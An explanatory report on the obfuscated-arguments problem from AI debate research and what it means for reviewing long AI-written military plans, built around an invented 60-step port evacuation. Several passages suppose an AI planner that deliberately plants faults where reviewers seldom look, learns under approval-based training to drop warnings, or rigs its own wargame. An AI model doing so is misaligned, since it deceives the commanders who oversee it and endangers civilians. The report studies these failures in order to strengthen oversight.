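# Long Military Plans Whose Every Step Looks Sound: Obfuscated Arguments and the Review of AI-Written Plans

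## How a long military plan is built and reviewed

A military plan is a written scheme for using armed forces to reach an objective, detailed enough for the units named in it to act on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines planning in terms of the objectives (ends), how to pursue them (ways), the forces and resources available (means), and the level of risk that those in charge will accept.

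Planners already ask language models, which are AI systems that produce text from written instructions, to do part of this work. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) note this in *MA-Bench*, a test of how well such models analyze a military mission. The people who must approve the plan may then receive a long document in which every step they check looks sound, even though the plan as a whole would fail. AI safety researchers encountered a similar difficulty in experiments on debate and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a fatal error that neither its author nor its critic can locate.

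No published experiment seems to have tested the obfuscated arguments problem directly on military plans, so how far it extends to them is largely an inference from related settings. Judging how well that evidence transfers requires knowing what a plan contains and what its reviewers see.

### From direction to a detailed plan

Planning begins when a higher headquarters tells a commander what it wants done. The commander's staff then works through a fixed sequence of steps. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), written for a US Air Force course taken by mid-career officers, lists seven: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the writing of the order. Other services and the joint staffs use variants of this method.

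In *mission analysis*, the staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff reads the order from above, the intelligence picture, the list of available forces and the commander's initial guidance. From these it identifies the tasks, including implied tasks, which the order doesn't state but the mission requires. An order to evacuate a port, for example, implies keeping the road to the port open. The staff also lists its constraints (what it must do) and restraints (what it must not do), the facts it can rely on, the information the commander still needs, and the risks to the mission and to the force. The staff ends by restating the mission in one sentence.

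Of these products, the assumptions matter most for what follows. An *assumption* is a statement that the staff treats as true, without proof, because planning cannot continue otherwise, for example "The neighboring country will let our aircraft cross its territory." A careful staff labels it as an assumption, assigns somebody to confirm it, and works out what to do if it turns out to be false. Trouble starts when a later draft drops the label. "We assume the airspace will be open" becomes "the airspace is open", and planners three stages later build a flight schedule on it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues warn that if the staff misses a judgment during mission analysis, or treats an uncertain one as fact, the mistake spreads through every later stage.

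The staff next develops several *courses of action*, which are possible ways of accomplishing the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others. At the Air Command and Staff College, students present a course of action with a narrative, a sketch, the command relationships, the capabilities it requires, and a concept for deploying and supplying the force. They also draw up a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does in each period.

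The staff then wargames a course of action in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, playing its own move, the adversary's likely response, and its own answer to that. It revises the draft based on what it learns, compares the surviving courses of action against criteria the commander has approved, and recommends one. This comparison can miss errors in the mission analysis, because all the candidates are based on the same one. If that analysis wrongly treats the airspace as open, every candidate may repeat the error, and the ranking will not reveal it.

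Once the commander has chosen a course of action, the staff writes the detailed plan or order. The staff adds branches and decision points in case the commander has to depart from the main line of events. A *branch* is a prepared alternative for a foreseeable change, such as the loss of a pier. A *decision point* is a time or place at which the commander must choose between the main line and a branch, and it includes the information needed to choose. A finished plan is closer to a tree than a list, and some of its paths will never be used.

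### The tests a plan has to meet

The governing US text is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, the keystone planning document according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*. Many descriptions of it, including the one in *MA-Bench*, still rest on the December 2020 edition, but a newer edition dated 1 July 2025 has replaced it. The Air Command and Staff College assigned the newer edition for its January to April 2026 course.

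The college teaches five tests for the validity of a course of action: suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness. The 2020 joint edition used "adequate" where the Air Force uses "suitable". Distinguishability asks whether the candidates differ enough to give the commander a real choice, so it drops out once the commander has chosen. Four tests remain for the finished plan:

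- *Adequate*: carrying out the plan would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.
- *Feasible*: the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has.
- *Acceptable*: the expected gain justifies the cost and the risk.
- *Complete*: the plan covers who does what, when, where, why and how, with no necessary task left out.

Tests such as feasibility and completeness apply to the whole plan. A plan can be infeasible even if each step is feasible on its own, since two steps may need the same ship on the same morning. Completeness is a property only of the whole plan. A reviewer with limited time will nonetheless tend to break the question into parts, because one person can check a part in an afternoon. *Step-by-step review* means checking each step or claim of a plan separately and approving the plan if all those checked pass.

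The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice and place the commander's judgment above it in all situations, so the tests do not automatically reject a plan. Somebody has to decide whether the plan is adequate, and that person relies on what the reviewers could see.

### Who does the reviewing

The commander's own staff reviews the plan first. Its members know the plan better than anyone else will, because they have read the source documents, played the wargame, and either written the plan or worked beside the people who did. This advantage shrinks when an AI system drafts the plan, because staff officers who would have learned its weak points by writing it have to find them by reading.

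A higher headquarters reviews the plan next. It knows more about neighboring operations and about resources that several commands want at once, but less about conditions on the ground. Civilian officials consider different questions. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, a commercial extract from the 2017 doctrine that later editions have superseded, describes in-progress reviews at which civilian and military leaders discuss a plan's assumptions and the risk they can accept during planning. These officials usually have fewer planners and less time than the people who wrote the plan. This is a general observation, and nobody seems to have published figures on the hours each group spends.

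According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a human planning team takes a week or more to write a mission analysis brief. The packets they built to resemble what a staff receives each contain ten to twelve documents and between 36,000 and 243,000 characters. A language model can draft a brief from such a packet with a single prompt, but a reviewer who wants to verify the draft against its sources still has to read the packet.

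Adding reviewers helps less if they disagree about what they see, and *MA-Bench* measured how much reviewers disagreed. Four planners with professional military credentials graded the same ten AI-written briefs, each against nineteen pass-or-fail requirements, for 190 judgments per planner. They did not have the source documents, which put them in roughly the position of a distant reviewer. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 judgments. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed less often on whether a brief had made a specified wrong move, but the researchers attribute that drop to confusing wording, since a "pass" on those items meant that the mistake was present. The study covers one stage of planning and a single small panel, but its questions were narrow, and judging a whole plan is harder.

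### An invented plan: evacuating a port in 60 steps

From here on, this report uses a single invented example. A hostile army is approaching a port city, and a task force has five days to evacuate 9,000 civilians by sea and air. An AI planner produces a 60-step plan. Under the plan, the task force first sets up a reception center in the city's stadium, then moves people by bus to the ferry terminal and the airfield, and finally withdraws the soldiers who guarded the road.

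The 60 steps rest on 400 checkable claims. The plan assumes, for example, that the bridge on the coast road and the ferry ramp can carry loaded buses, that the eastern pier is deep enough for the hospital ship, that the stadium has a working water supply, and that the ferry crews will report for duty. A reviewer can check the pier's depth on a chart in a minute, but an engineer has to inspect the bridge on site, and no one can verify before the day whether the crews will come. The number 400 is invented but reasonable, since the experts behind *MA-Bench* wrote between 74 and 170 separate requirements for a brief of at most 3,000 words that covers only mission analysis.

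Suppose that reviewers go through the 60 steps, find each one reasonable, and approve the plan. It can still fail in three ways.

With a *hidden false step*, a few of the claims are false and nobody knows which. Suppose three of the 400 are wrong and together they halve the flow of people through the ferry terminal. An experienced logistics officer might suspect that the conclusion is wrong, because past evacuations through ports of this size took twice as long. But the officer cannot name the faulty claims, and the planner can defend each of the 400 with a source or calculation that looks respectable.

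*Accumulated risk* can arise even when every claim in a plan is true. Each step is likely to succeed, but the chance that all of them do is low. If the evacuation depends on all 60 steps, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance that the whole evacuation works is 0.99 to the 60th power, or about 55 percent. A reviewer could correctly judge each step "very likely to work" and still approve a plan with about a 45 percent chance of failing.

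In a failure by *interaction or omission*, each step is sound alone, but steps conflict or a needed step is missing. For example, step 22 might use the harbor's only two tugs to bring in the hospital ship at six in the morning, while step 37 uses the same tugs at the same hour to move the ferries. The plan might also provide fuel for the buses to reach the terminal but not to return, an omission that leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to catch.

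Only the hidden false step is an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, because the failure comes from an error at a definite place that neither side can find. Accumulated risk has no such place. A conflict over tugs does have one, but a reviewer can find it by laying all 60 steps on one timeline. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a method that locates false claims may do nothing for a plan whose claims are all true. Real plans can have several of these faults at once, and an outside observer sees the same result whichever faults are present, which is that civilians are still on the quay on the sixth day.

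### Three planners, one document

Reviewers cannot yet tell from the faults why the planner produced them. Suppose the claim that the ferry ramp can carry loaded buses is false.

Three AI planners could write the same false sentence about the ramp's capacity, citing the same port survey, for different reasons. The first intends to deceive. It pursues an aim that a failed evacuation would serve, and it chose a claim that reviewers were unlikely to test. The second has no such aim, but its developers trained it by rewarding plans that reviewers approved. Drafts that flagged the ramp as unverified scored worse than drafts that stated its capacity without qualification, so the model learned to leave out such warnings. The third misread a table in the survey.

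Deception and obfuscation are different, though they can occur together. A planner that says the ramp is strong enough when it knows otherwise is telling an ordinary lie, and a critic with the same knowledge could point it out. In an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, the planner cannot find the fault either, perhaps because it gathered whatever claims supported its conclusion without checking which were true. An honest planner that makes a mistake can also be unable to find it.

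The cause of the faults does affect where a reviewer should expect to find them, though this is inferred from how the three planners come about and has not been measured. Simple errors should fall all over the plan, including the parts that reviewers know well, so a clean result on those parts gives some reason to trust the rest. Training for approval weakens that inference because it penalized the faults that reviewers noticed, which tended to disappear, and left the ones they missed. The remaining faults should therefore be concentrated where reviewers do not look. A deliberate deceiver may place faults there too, and may also adapt its answers when someone starts asking about the ramp.

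To know which of these inferences applies, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the plan, such as the record of how developers trained the planner or the results of its earlier plans in exercises.

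## The obfuscated-arguments problem and how far it carries over to plans

A reviewer who cannot check all 400 claims in the port plan could reward a second AI system for finding a false one. The planner would defend its plan, the second system would attack it, and the reviewer would only have to settle the points on which they disagreed. AI safety researchers call this arrangement *debate*. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and the one the judge picks is rewarded. Researchers proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly, and they found the obfuscated-arguments problem when they tested it with people as the debaters.

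### How one flaw was supposed to expose a whole argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a system by having it play this game many times against a copy of itself, so that it learns whatever wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the researchers treat as open to testing.

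Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little work a refutation could take. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, gives a wrong count of the primes below a million, and the judge has no time to recount them. Bob, her opponent, has her give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again picks a wrong part. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each split and whether that last number is prime.

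Researchers picture such an argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, the claims that support it branch out below, and the *leaves* at the ends are statements simple enough for the judge to check. A debate follows one path down to one leaf. According to Irving and colleagues, a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better from watching one game between them. If Bob does his best to lead Alice to a false leaf and fails, the tree probably has none. In the port plan, nine splits would be enough to narrow 400 claims to one.

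This only works if one flaw is enough to lose the debate, which *AI safety via debate* makes an explicit rule. The paper acknowledges that the rule is awkward for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because they can survive the loss of one piece. It suggests that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated confidence in it.

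In the paper's small experiment, a judging program had to tell which handwritten digit an image showed after seeing only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent when two debating programs chose them. But both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one could search it for the pixels that would most weaken its opponent's case. Bob needs a similar advantage in the prime example, because he has to know which half is wrong at every split. The paper's mathematical results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know this.

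### Physics puzzles with human debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at the AI company OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. Debaters who understood physics stood in for a highly capable AI system, and people who knew little physics judged them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

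Debates in free text did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or draw attention to something else. So the team added a structure close to the splitting in the 2018 proposal. In each round, both debaters supported their position with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round then focused on one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrow dispute.

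In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that better rules had fixed several problems, but that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They drew such arguments as trees for three of the puzzles, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree supported a wrong answer, so it had to contain a mistake, but they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every claim. Bob has to know which half of the tree contains the mistake, and at the early branches Barnes and Christiano could not tell.

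The honest arguments were also long. One already had about 30 claims when the researchers had written out less than half of its tree. The two sides disagreed very little about its leaves. At most, one side called a claim practically certain and the other called it 96 percent likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

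From these cases they drew up the conditions for an obfuscated argument:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

These conditions do harm mainly because a sound argument can be just as large and *conjunctive*, meaning that it needs all of its parts to be true. A dishonest critic can then claim that a sound argument must contain a flaw somewhere, and the judge hears nearly the same exchange whether the argument is sound or flawed.

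| | Obfuscated argument | Sound argument of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| Its defender says | A flaw is too unlikely to matter | A flaw is too unlikely to matter |
| Its critic says | There is a flaw, but I can't say where | There is a flaw, but I can't say where |
| A spot check finds | Almost always a true claim | Always a true claim |

An honest debater with a sound argument has one possible defense, which is to persuade the judge that a critic this skilled would have found any flaw. The critic's failure to name one would then count in the argument's favor. The problem therefore arises only if the honest debater cannot make that case. The claim about the critic may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from long experience that the judge cannot check.

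The evidence for this is thinner than later accounts suggest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. Barnes was more careful. In April 2021 she told Filan, who interviews alignment researchers for a podcast, that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can construct obfuscated arguments. The researchers had written some, looked them over and judged that a practiced debater could produce more. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically." The 2020 work clearly describes the problem and gives some worked cases, but it doesn't measure how often judges are fooled.

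### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example that makes the difficulty easier to see. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has published those primes, and finding them is far beyond known methods, but a quick calculation called a primality test shows that the number is not prime.

The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater says it does, shows the result of a primality test, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If both claims were true, it would have no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but, according to Barnes and Christiano, cannot say which. Someone who could reliably pick the false claim at each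 split could keep halving the range until only a factor was left, and so factor RSA-2048, which nobody can do.

With just two ranges, the honest debater could object safely, because one prime factor lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other lies above it. The difficulty arises with many ranges, as in the version in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate. Suppose the dishonest debater draws 400 ranges so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor, then claims that all of them are empty. At most two of those claims are false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest one can only start checking ranges.

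The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof: "There is a mistake in it, but I can't find it." But the proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If an expert looks for one and finds none, that is real evidence that the proof is sound. Failing to find a factor in one of the 400 ranges is hardly evidence that the range contains none, because everybody fails at that. The judge could learn to recognize arguments like the one about the 400 ranges and refuse them.

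Barnes and Christiano admit this weakness and say they don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. They worry about subjects in which the two kinds of argument look alike. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because it was needlessly complicated. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and any judge who doesn't know the field being debated has the same problem.

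### Why such arguments arise, and why cross-examination did not help

When somebody supports a doubtful conclusion with several claims that are each probably true, the doubt remains but is spread over those claims. Supporting each of them in the same way spreads it further. Suppose one of the claims must be false, and each round splits every claim into two that are equally likely to contain the error. After nine rounds there are 512 claims, each with about a 0.2 percent chance of being the false one. The honest critic can only tell the judge that any given claim is 99.8 percent likely to be true, while its defender says it is true, and few judges could tell those positions apart.

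Experts also often know more than they can write down. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90 percent confident about many questions without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. The expert may rely on a feel for the subject that comes from hundreds of earlier cases. With that feel, the expert can recognize that a conclusion is wrong but still be unable to find the error, because the opponent's argument divides the subject differently from the way the expert does.

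Cross-examination was the team's answer to a different trick. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice together with the air inside it at one point, and the ice alone at another. Each claim was true in one of the two senses, but no single sense made all of them true. The team's remedy was to keep a copy of each debater as it was when it made a statement, and let the opponent ask the copy what it had meant. The copy doesn't know which later dispute its answer will affect, so it has to commit to one meaning or contradict itself. (People cannot be copied, so one version of the game used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.)

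That works against a debater who keeps changing position, but a debater making an obfuscated argument doesn't need to. If a reviewer asks the AI planner what it means by saying that the ferry ramp can carry loaded buses, it might reply, "One twelve-ton bus at a time, at any state of the tide," and give the same reply every time. The reviewer then knows exactly what the claim about the ramp means, but not whether it is true, or whether the plan's real fault is among the other 399 claims.

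### What spot checks can find in the port plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a critic who has no idea where the error in an obfuscated argument is can do no better than guess at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random probing would reveal its flaws, either because the argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw or because it stays correct unless it has many. The port plan shows how much it matters whether a single flaw can make an argument wrong.

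Suppose that an evacuation plan makes 400 claims, that 2 of them are false, that either one would ruin the evacuation, and that a reviewer has time to check 40 claims chosen at random. The chance that the sample leaves out the first false claim is 360 in 400. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 359 in 399. The chance that the reviewer checks neither is therefore about 81 percent, so the reviewer would most likely find nothing wrong and approve the plan.

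| False claims among the 400 | Claims checked at random | Chance of missing every false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 81% |
| 2 | 200 | 25% |
| 2 | 311 | 5% |
| 40 | 28 | 5% |
| 40 | 40 | about 1% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two false claims, the reviewer has to check 311 claims, more than three quarters of the plan. Suppose instead that spare buses and a second pier give the plan so much slack that the evacuation fails only if 40 claims are false. Then 40 random checks would miss every false claim in a failing plan less than 2 percent of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the plan is safe.

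A clean result is only weak evidence that the fragile plan is sound. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking the plan is equally likely to have two fatal errors or none. If the reviewer then finds no errors in 40 checks, the chance that the plan has them drops only from 50 to 45 percent.

These figures also assume that the reviewer always recognizes a false claim when checking it, which is optimistic for claims about the bridge or the ferry crews. If the reviewer recognizes a false claim only half the time, the chance of finding neither error with 40 checks rises from 81 to 90 percent. Even a reviewer who checked all 400 claims would miss both errors a quarter of the time.

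Real reviewers check the claims that seem most important or most doubtful, rather than choosing at random. An experienced officer's choices may be much better than random ones. They may also be worse if training for approval has left the planner's errors where reviewers seldom look, whereas no planner can learn to avoid a random sample.

### How well the analogy holds

A brief search found no published work that extends the obfuscated-arguments problem to military plans, though such work may exist. The nearest military writing raises related worries. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy magazine, describes staffs that treat a coherent AI-generated recommendation as a substitute for a decision. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders will one day carry out machine-made strategies that are valid but incomprehensible. With an obfuscated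 plan, officers would instead understand every step, but the plan would still be wrong.

The researchers who studied debate had plans in mind, though not military ones. If a model recommends a plan because of its consequences, Barnes and Christiano want the model to tell people what those consequences are. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a request for a research plan with a justification for each step, and notes that a person would have to make a great many judgments to check the whole plan. The same post describes Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power. Legislators passed the laws without seeing what those phrases did. Moses knew where the phrases were, so this was deception rather than obfuscation in the strict sense, but it shows that a long document can pass a formal review when its effect depends on a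 few lines.

Military plans also have the features that cause the problem. They are long, and many of their steps depend on one another. Like the logistics officer in the port example, an experienced officer may be sure that a plan will fail without being able to show why. This casts doubt on a common argument for using AI in planning, which is that a person can check an AI-written draft in much less time than it takes to write one from scratch. Breaking Defense (2023) reports this view from experts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. It is plausible for mistakes that a knowledgeable reader notices on the page. But when the mistake is in a sentence about a ferry ramp that looks sound, the reviewer has to redo a large part of the planners' work to find it.

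There are four good reasons to doubt the analogy.

One objection is that a plan can succeed even if many of its claims are false, whereas a single false step makes a proof invalid. If the stadium has no running water, the task force can bring in bottled water. A modest number of spot checks is enough for a plan with this kind of slack, such as the version of the port plan that fails only when 40 claims are false. The objection is right about such plans, but a reviewer has to know whether a plan has that slack and can't tell from its length. A second pier looks like slack until someone notices that both piers depend on the same two tugs. A planner under pressure to finish in five days may also have used up the slack to make the schedule fit.

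**Commanders can change a plan while carrying it out.** Nobody can repair a proof after relying on it, but a military plan has branches and decision points so that commanders can correct course. If the first bus damages the ramp on the first morning, the task force can send the remaining buses to the airfield. A hidden error therefore does less damage if it appears early and leaves an alternative open. Being able to change the plan helps much less with errors that appear late or follow a step that nobody can undo. Once the soldiers guarding the road have withdrawn, a commander who finds 2,000 people still at the stadium cannot simply put the soldiers back. The branches also rest on claims of their own, and some may rest on the same false claim as the main plan.

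**An enemy reacts.** Many statements in a plan are forecasts of what somebody else will choose to do, and no inspection can establish beforehand that they are true. A hostile army may speed up because it sees the ferries arriving, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 are fixed. In this respect, a plan is harder to verify than the physics arguments were.

But an enemy's reaction can also be useful to a reviewer. In Go, a strong opponent's replies can show that a move was bad even if nobody can explain why, and a wargame with a determined opposing team can do the same for a plan. The result depends on who chooses the enemy's moves. *AI safety via debate* warns that in a simulation involving chance, a dishonest debater could pick the random events so that every step looks plausible even though the final result is extremely unlikely. An AI planner that writes both sides of its own wargame could produce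 such a sequence, intentionally or not. The enemy would hesitate at the river, misread the ferries, and stop for the night, and a reviewer could accept each step as something a real army might do.

**A commander may reject a plan without naming a flaw.** In the 2019 debates, a critic who could not point to a flaw lost, but a commander can say, "I don't believe this will work in five days," and ask for another plan. Of the four objections, this one weakens the analogy most, because the authority to refuse is a normal part of planning and needs no new technique.

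Rejecting suspicious plans does more harm when more sound plans look equally suspicious. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written plans would fail, and a skeptical officer rejects 16 of those 20 but also 24 of the 80 sound ones. Then 24 of the 40 rejected plans, or 60 percent, would have worked. In the port, the task force has to move 1,800 people a day to get 9,000 out in five days. If a new plan takes a day to write and the pace cannot rise, 1,800 people stay behind even when the new plan works perfectly. Suppose the original plan would strand 4,500 people if it failed. Rejecting it then leaves fewer people behind on average only if its chance of failure is above 40 percent, assuming the replacement is certain to succeed. If the same planner writes the replacement and it is as likely to fail as the original, the commander loses a day without reducing the risk of failure.

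AI researchers have accepted a similar drawback more easily. The debate rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject some true arguments along with false ones, because the rules provide no way to tell them apart when the conclusion depends too delicately on its parts. This is cautious in training, where a rejected argument does no harm in the world and the system can learn to offer a sturdier one. A commander with an army approaching the port cannot safely refuse every doubtful plan, because doing so leaves the civilians where they are.

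Rejecting plans on suspicion would also give too much power to anyone who wants to block one, since "there must be a mistake in it somewhere" can be said of any long plan. For a similar problem with debaters who plead ignorance, *AI safety via debate* proposes that the judge reward them only if they can show that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise pleading ignorance would always be the safe move. A commander could likewise ask doubters to justify their doubt. An officer who says only that the plan is long and complicated would fail this test. The logistics officer would pass, because the record of past evacuations is evidence against this plan in particular, even though it doesn't point to any of the 400 claims.

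## Why approving every step does not approve the plan

A reviewer who found and corrected every false claim in the port plan would still not know whether the plan would work. Small risks can add up over 60 steps, and steps that work well alone can interfere with each other.

### How the risks of 60 steps combine

Suppose specialists examine the steps they know best and rate each one 98 percent likely to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 60 succeed is about 30 percent. At 99 percent per step, it would be about 55 percent. Few reviewers could tell a 98 percent step from a 99 percent one, but that one-point difference makes the plan more likely to succeed than to fail.

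The ratings do not show whether the steps fail independently, so on their own they put the plan's chance of success anywhere between 0 and 98 percent. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the five days could go, and each of the 60 steps fails in two of them. If all the steps fail in the same two, the evacuation succeeds in the other 98. If the failures overlap as little as possible, the first 50 steps are enough to cause a failure in all 100, and the evacuation never succeeds.

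For *n* steps with chances of success p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because several events cannot all happen more often than the rarest of them does. The lower limit holds because a plan's chance of failure cannot exceed the sum of its steps' chances of failure. For sixty steps that each have a 2 percent chance of failure, that sum is 120 percent, so the lower limit on the plan's chance of success is zero.

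| Chance that each of 60 steps succeeds | Lowest possible chance for the plan | Chance if steps are independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 98% | 0% | 30% | 98% |
| 99% | 40% | 55% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 70% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 94% | 99.9% |

A reviewer who doesn't know how the steps affect each other can be sure the plan has a 90 percent chance of success only if the steps fail, on average, no more than once in 600 attempts.

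In a real plan, many steps depend on the same things, such as one port and one weather forecast. Suppose half of each step's 2 percent risk comes from a 1 percent chance of a storm that would stop every step, and the other half is independent. The plan's chance of success is then about 54 percent instead of 30, because the failures caused by the storm happen together, which leaves more cases in which nothing goes wrong.

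This only works if the specialists included the storm in their 98 percent, and they will often have left such risks out. An engineer who rates the loading of the buses probably assumes the port is open, and so does everyone else. If the port has only an 80 percent chance of staying open, the plan's chance of success falls to 80 percent of 30 percent, or 24 percent. Even if every step were certain to work in an open port, the plan would have at most an 80 percent chance of success, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the 60 ratings.

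Reviewers can remove this ambiguity by asking how likely each step is to work if everything before it has gone to plan. As long as nobody takes the port for granted, multiplying the 60 answers gives the exact chance that every step succeeds, whether or not the steps are independent. But to answer for step 37, a specialist has to know what the first 36 steps will have used up, moved or damaged, which is much more work than checking step 37 alone.

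All these figures treat every step as essential, so real slack in the plan would raise them.

### How people judge a chain of likely events

A reviewer who judges a plan's chances by feel, instead of multiplying the chances of its steps, will probably be too optimistic. Bar-Hillel tested this kind of judgment in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), and Tversky and Kahneman describe the test in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, with each marble going back before the next draw. The second bet wins only 48 percent of the time, but a significant majority preferred it.

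People made the opposite mistake when they could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red. That bet wins 52 percent of the time, yet most people preferred the even bet. Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by *anchoring*, in which people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little. They apply this to planning. A project usually needs every event in a series to happen, so people who anchor on the high chance of each step will be too confident that the whole project will succeed.

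The bets show which way people err but not how far, because the chances differed by only two percentage points. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured how far in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. They showed 41 students repeated draws from four boxes of marbles, then asked for the chance of drawing a given color from one box and a given color from another. The students judged single draws well, erring by no more than 3 percentage points on average. When they judged pairs of draws from memory, they overestimated the chance by 20 points on average. Students who could see their own single-draw estimates written on the boxes overestimated it by 8 points. In another experiment, with 29 students, seeing more draws did not reduce the overestimate. The students knew the separate chances fairly well, so their main difficulty was combining them.

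For 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, a weighted average of the two chances predicted their answers better than the product did. With the researchers' weights, chances of 85 and 65 percent average to 69 percent, but the correct joint chance is 55 percent. The experiments covered only pairs, but averaging 60 steps of 98 percent would give 98 percent. Reviewers who approve a plan because every step looks 98 percent safe make much the same mistake.

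Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found a more basic misunderstanding. He showed people three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop on black. The answer cannot be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, but fewer than half of the people consistently kept within that limit. Fischhoff also framed the task as a lottery, as plain percentages and as the risk from a leaking waste site, and many people misunderstood every version. He lists several likely reasons, including that a coherent scenario is persuasive and that one weak link tends to go unnoticed among strong ones. Both could apply to a well-written AI plan, although he did not test such plans.

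None of these experiments tested military planners or a chain of 60 steps. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated and unique events, with and without causal links between them. Its results suggest that people use different strategies in different situations, so we can't assume the 20-point error would be the same for military plans. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed, so a reviewer may be too pessimistic about a plan with three separate ways out of the city.

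The reviewers can easily fix the part of the problem that is only arithmetic by writing down the chances and multiplying them with a calculator.

### Conflicts between steps

Multiplying does not reveal that two steps need the same tugs, because each specialist assumed that the tugs would be free. Somebody has to check steps together to find such conflicts. Sixty steps form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. At one minute each, checking the pairs would take about 30 hours, and checking the groups of three would take about 570 hours, or nearly 24 days without a break, but the task force has five days.

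Checking every pair of steps can still miss a problem. Suppose the ferry terminal holds 12,000 liters of diesel. Step 14 draws 5,000 liters for the buses, step 31 draws 5,000 for the ferries, and step 44 draws 5,000 for the generators that light the quay. The terminal has enough for any two of these steps, which use 10,000 liters, but not for all three, which use 15,000. A reviewer who checked every step and all 1,770 pairs would therefore miss the shortage.

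A reviewer could expose this conflict by adding up the diesel that every step takes from the terminal, because the total exceeds the supply. The synchronization matrix allows a similar check for units. Someone still has to decide which resources to track. Planners will think of fuel, ships and buses, but they may overlook the only harbor pilot, or the one gate that both buses and ambulances use to leave the stadium.

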